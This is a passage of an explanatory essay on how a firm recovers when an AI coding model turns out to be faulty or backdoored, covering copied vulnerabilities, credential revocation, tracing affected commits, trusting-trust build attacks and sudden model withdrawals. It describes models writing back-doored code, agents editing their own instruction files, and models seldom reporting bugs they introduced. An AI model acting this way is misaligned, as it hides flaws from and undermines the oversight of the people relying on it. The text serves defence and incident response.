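He also suggests that people review the specification instead of every line of generated code. That would be risky with a faulty model, because the specification could be clean, like Thompson's source, while the program contained a back door. A good specification would still help with repairs, since another model could use it to rewrite a suspect component from scratch.

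### How a clean model can spread old flaws

A replacement model may copy flaws from its predecessor's code even if the replacement itself has no fault. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in whether the existing code was secure.

In the more realistic experiment, an agent had to rewrite code that had been removed around each of 20 known memory-safety bugs in five open-source C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. Five models each attempted every version five times. An attempt counted as secure if the project built and an input known to trigger the original bug no longer triggered it.

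Every model did worse with the insecure examples. The share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%.

In the other experiment, agents completed 96 tasks, each of which was to write a new web service in a project that already had between zero and five others. Compared with projects that had no other services, the share of results that were both correct and secure was on average 3.4 percentage points lower when the existing services were insecure and 4.4 points higher when they were secure. The effect was smaller in this experiment, probably because the agents didn't need the other services to complete the task.

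The 35.4-point difference applies to work that closely resembles existing code, because Sun and colleagues chose bugs with similar code elsewhere in the project. If a replacement agent wrote 200 pieces of code like this beside uncorrected flaws, about 70 more would be insecure than if someone had corrected the flaws first. Sun and colleagues also worry that flaws will accumulate as agents copy one another's work, which is plausible, but they tested only one round of copying.

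Instructions helped only partly. Warning the agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points. Telling them to follow the project's style widened the gaps to between 39 and 55 points, so a firm may need to remove style advice from its instruction files during a repair.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to check their own insecure code, the models identified the bug 69.9% of the time on average. The five models seldom mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user most often, in 11.8% of cases, and three models never did. It is therefore worth asking even an uncompromised model for a separate review.

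### Stopping the model and revoking its access

Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues write in *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026) that most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems, but far fewer have decided what to do if one is compromised.

The firm should first establish which products ran the faulty version and between which dates, including products that selected it automatically or used it as a fallback. If the firm can't find this out quickly, it is safer to stop every agent that might have used the version and narrow the list later. Staff should copy the session logs before they reset any machine, because some agents keep their logs only there.

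The next step is to revoke every credential the agents could have reached. OWASP compares the reach of a compromised agent with a developer's full permissions to that of a compromised workstation. The logs may not show every key an agent read, so the firm should replace all the keys on the machine. It should issue the new ones only after the agent has stopped, or the agent may read those too.

Before starting a replacement model, someone should also check the files that guide it. OWASP warns that an agent can change its own instruction files, and the new model would then load whatever the old one left there. The harness can also carry contamination. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that when a coding agent modifies itself, its later versions can inherit a tendency to write vulnerable code, although not every attempt to cause this succeeded.

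### Finding the affected commits

Suppose a firm made 100,000 commits in the past year. Agents helped with 30% of them, and half of those have no marker. For about ten weeks, or a fifth of the year, all the agents ran a model version that later proves faulty. If work was steady, the faulty version contributed to 6,000 commits, of which 3,000 have markers.

The firm's records determine how many commits it must examine. The table assumes ten minutes for each:

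| What the records show | Commits to examine | Hours | Affected commits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI-assisted commit, with the model version | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Every AI-assisted commit, but no versions or dates | 30,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Versions on half the AI-assisted commits; examine only those from the faulty version | 3,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| The same records; examine all unmarked commits too | 88,000 | 14,667 | 6,000 |
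| The same records, plus the dates the version was in use | 20,000 | 3,333 | 6,000 |

The review in the third row takes the least time, but it misses half the affected code. To cover the rest, the firm has to examine all 85,000 unmarked commits, including 70,000 that people wrote without an agent. Knowing the dates saves more than 11,000 hours.

Software that tries to recognise AI-written code is a poor substitute for records. The coding-tool vendor Augment Code cites a score of about 77 out of 100 for one detector. A detector that caught 77% of AI code and wrongly flagged 23% of human code would get about that score on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI samples. It would flag 27,650 of the 85,000 unmarked commits, but only 11,550 of those would be AI-assisted, and it would miss another 3,450 AI-assisted commits. It also wouldn't identify which model wrote the code.

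Markers are more useful, but not fully reliable. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) checked 200 pull requests made with Claude Code and found that the model named in the description matched the one named in the commits in 96% to 99% of cases. Both could still be wrong if Claude Code had passed a request to another model.

Nesbitt (2026) scanned the repositories behind popular packages but reports that the scan missed declarations stored in git notes, which are kept separately from the commits. A firm's own search should include git notes. Nesbitt also counted a one-line commit the same as one of ten thousand lines, so ten minutes per commit is a rough average at best.

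Keeping good records takes little work compared with finding and repairing the code. Monperrus advises developers to pin the model version, log every run and keep the full record of what the agent did. According to Augment Code, commits from Copilot's unattended agent already include a link to the session log. A firm using coding agents should also tell developers that marking code as AI-written won't count against them, or they may stop doing it.

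### Reviewing, repairing and rebuilding

Even 20,000 commits are too many to examine at once, so the firm should rank them by what the code protects. Code for logins, payments, permissions and software updates comes first, along with anything that other companies install. Shared libraries and example code should also rank high, because agents and people are likely to copy them. If 5% of the 20,000 commits fall into these groups, 25 people could review them in a week, spending an hour on each.

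Reviewers should examine the current code, since later changes may have removed a flaw or copied it elsewhere. Undoing old commits could break work that depends on them. When reviewers confirm a flaw, they should search the whole codebase for the same pattern, including code written before and after the ten weeks.

The firm can't assume that someone checked this code when it was new. In Hua's sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from another account. Many of these pull requests were in the developers' own public projects, so company code may get more scrutiny. The new reviewers should be people, static analysers or models from another family.

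The firm can then check a random sample of the other 19,000 commits. If reviewers examine 300 and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain a flaw they would have recognised. That still allows for up to 190 flawed commits, which may be acceptable in software that produces internal reports but not in a medical device.

Finally, the firm has to rebuild its programs from the repaired source, using tools the agents couldn't have altered. Tools other than the compiler matter too. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, altered one small utility used in building NixOS, a version of Linux. The alteration reached 3,790 of the 3,791 programs they could test from the command line, although all the source code was clean.

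Wheeler's check would miss this because it changes the compiler but can leave the same altered utility in both of the builds it compares. Rebuilding a program to see whether the result is identical fails for the same reason. A firm whose agents had access to its build machines should therefore set up new machines with tools from a trusted outside source.

Signed build records can't replace this work. VentureBeat describes 84 malicious packages that had valid records because the correct system had built them from the correct repository. It also reports that OpenAI revoked security certificates for its Mac software and required all desktop users to update after attackers compromised two employees' devices. A firm that sells software may have to do the same, since its customers remain exposed until they install the repaired version.

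### Working without the tool

Staff may lose access to a model with almost no warning. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that a US government directive on 12 June forced the company to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The reason was national security, not a known fault in the code the models wrote, but a compromised model could be withdrawn just as suddenly.

Hua measured how the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 affected 297 developers. Most of their work moved to Claude Opus 4.8, and their output barely changed. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after it returned. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

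This case is easier than the one most firms would face, because the developers had used Fable 5 for only three days and its replacement worked in the same product. The replacement also came from the same model family, so it might share the fault that made the firm stop using Fable 5. The merge rate is a weak test of quality, because developers merged nearly all their work whichever model they used.

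Losing a whole service appears to be more disruptive. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared AI outages with the release of automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing new programs fell to about two-thirds of its normal level. It was equally low two days later, then rebounded on the third day. Programs already running kept trading as usual. So at a firm with a faulty model, new work may slow down while the flawed code keeps running.

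People may also resist the change. In March 2026 the US defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's tools within six months, after a dispute over limits on their military use. The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that staff and contractors were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* adds that swapping the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

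A firm should block the faulty model version centrally instead of asking staff to stop using it. It should decide in advance who can give that order, because a manager with a deadline has a strong reason to wait for more evidence. Work on internal tools can resume with another model fairly soon, while releases of sensitive code wait for review.

With fewer working tools and a large backlog, the firm will be tempted to give the repairs to the new agents straight away. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that people should first correct the code that agents are most likely to copy. The agents will then have secure examples to follow when they repair the rest.
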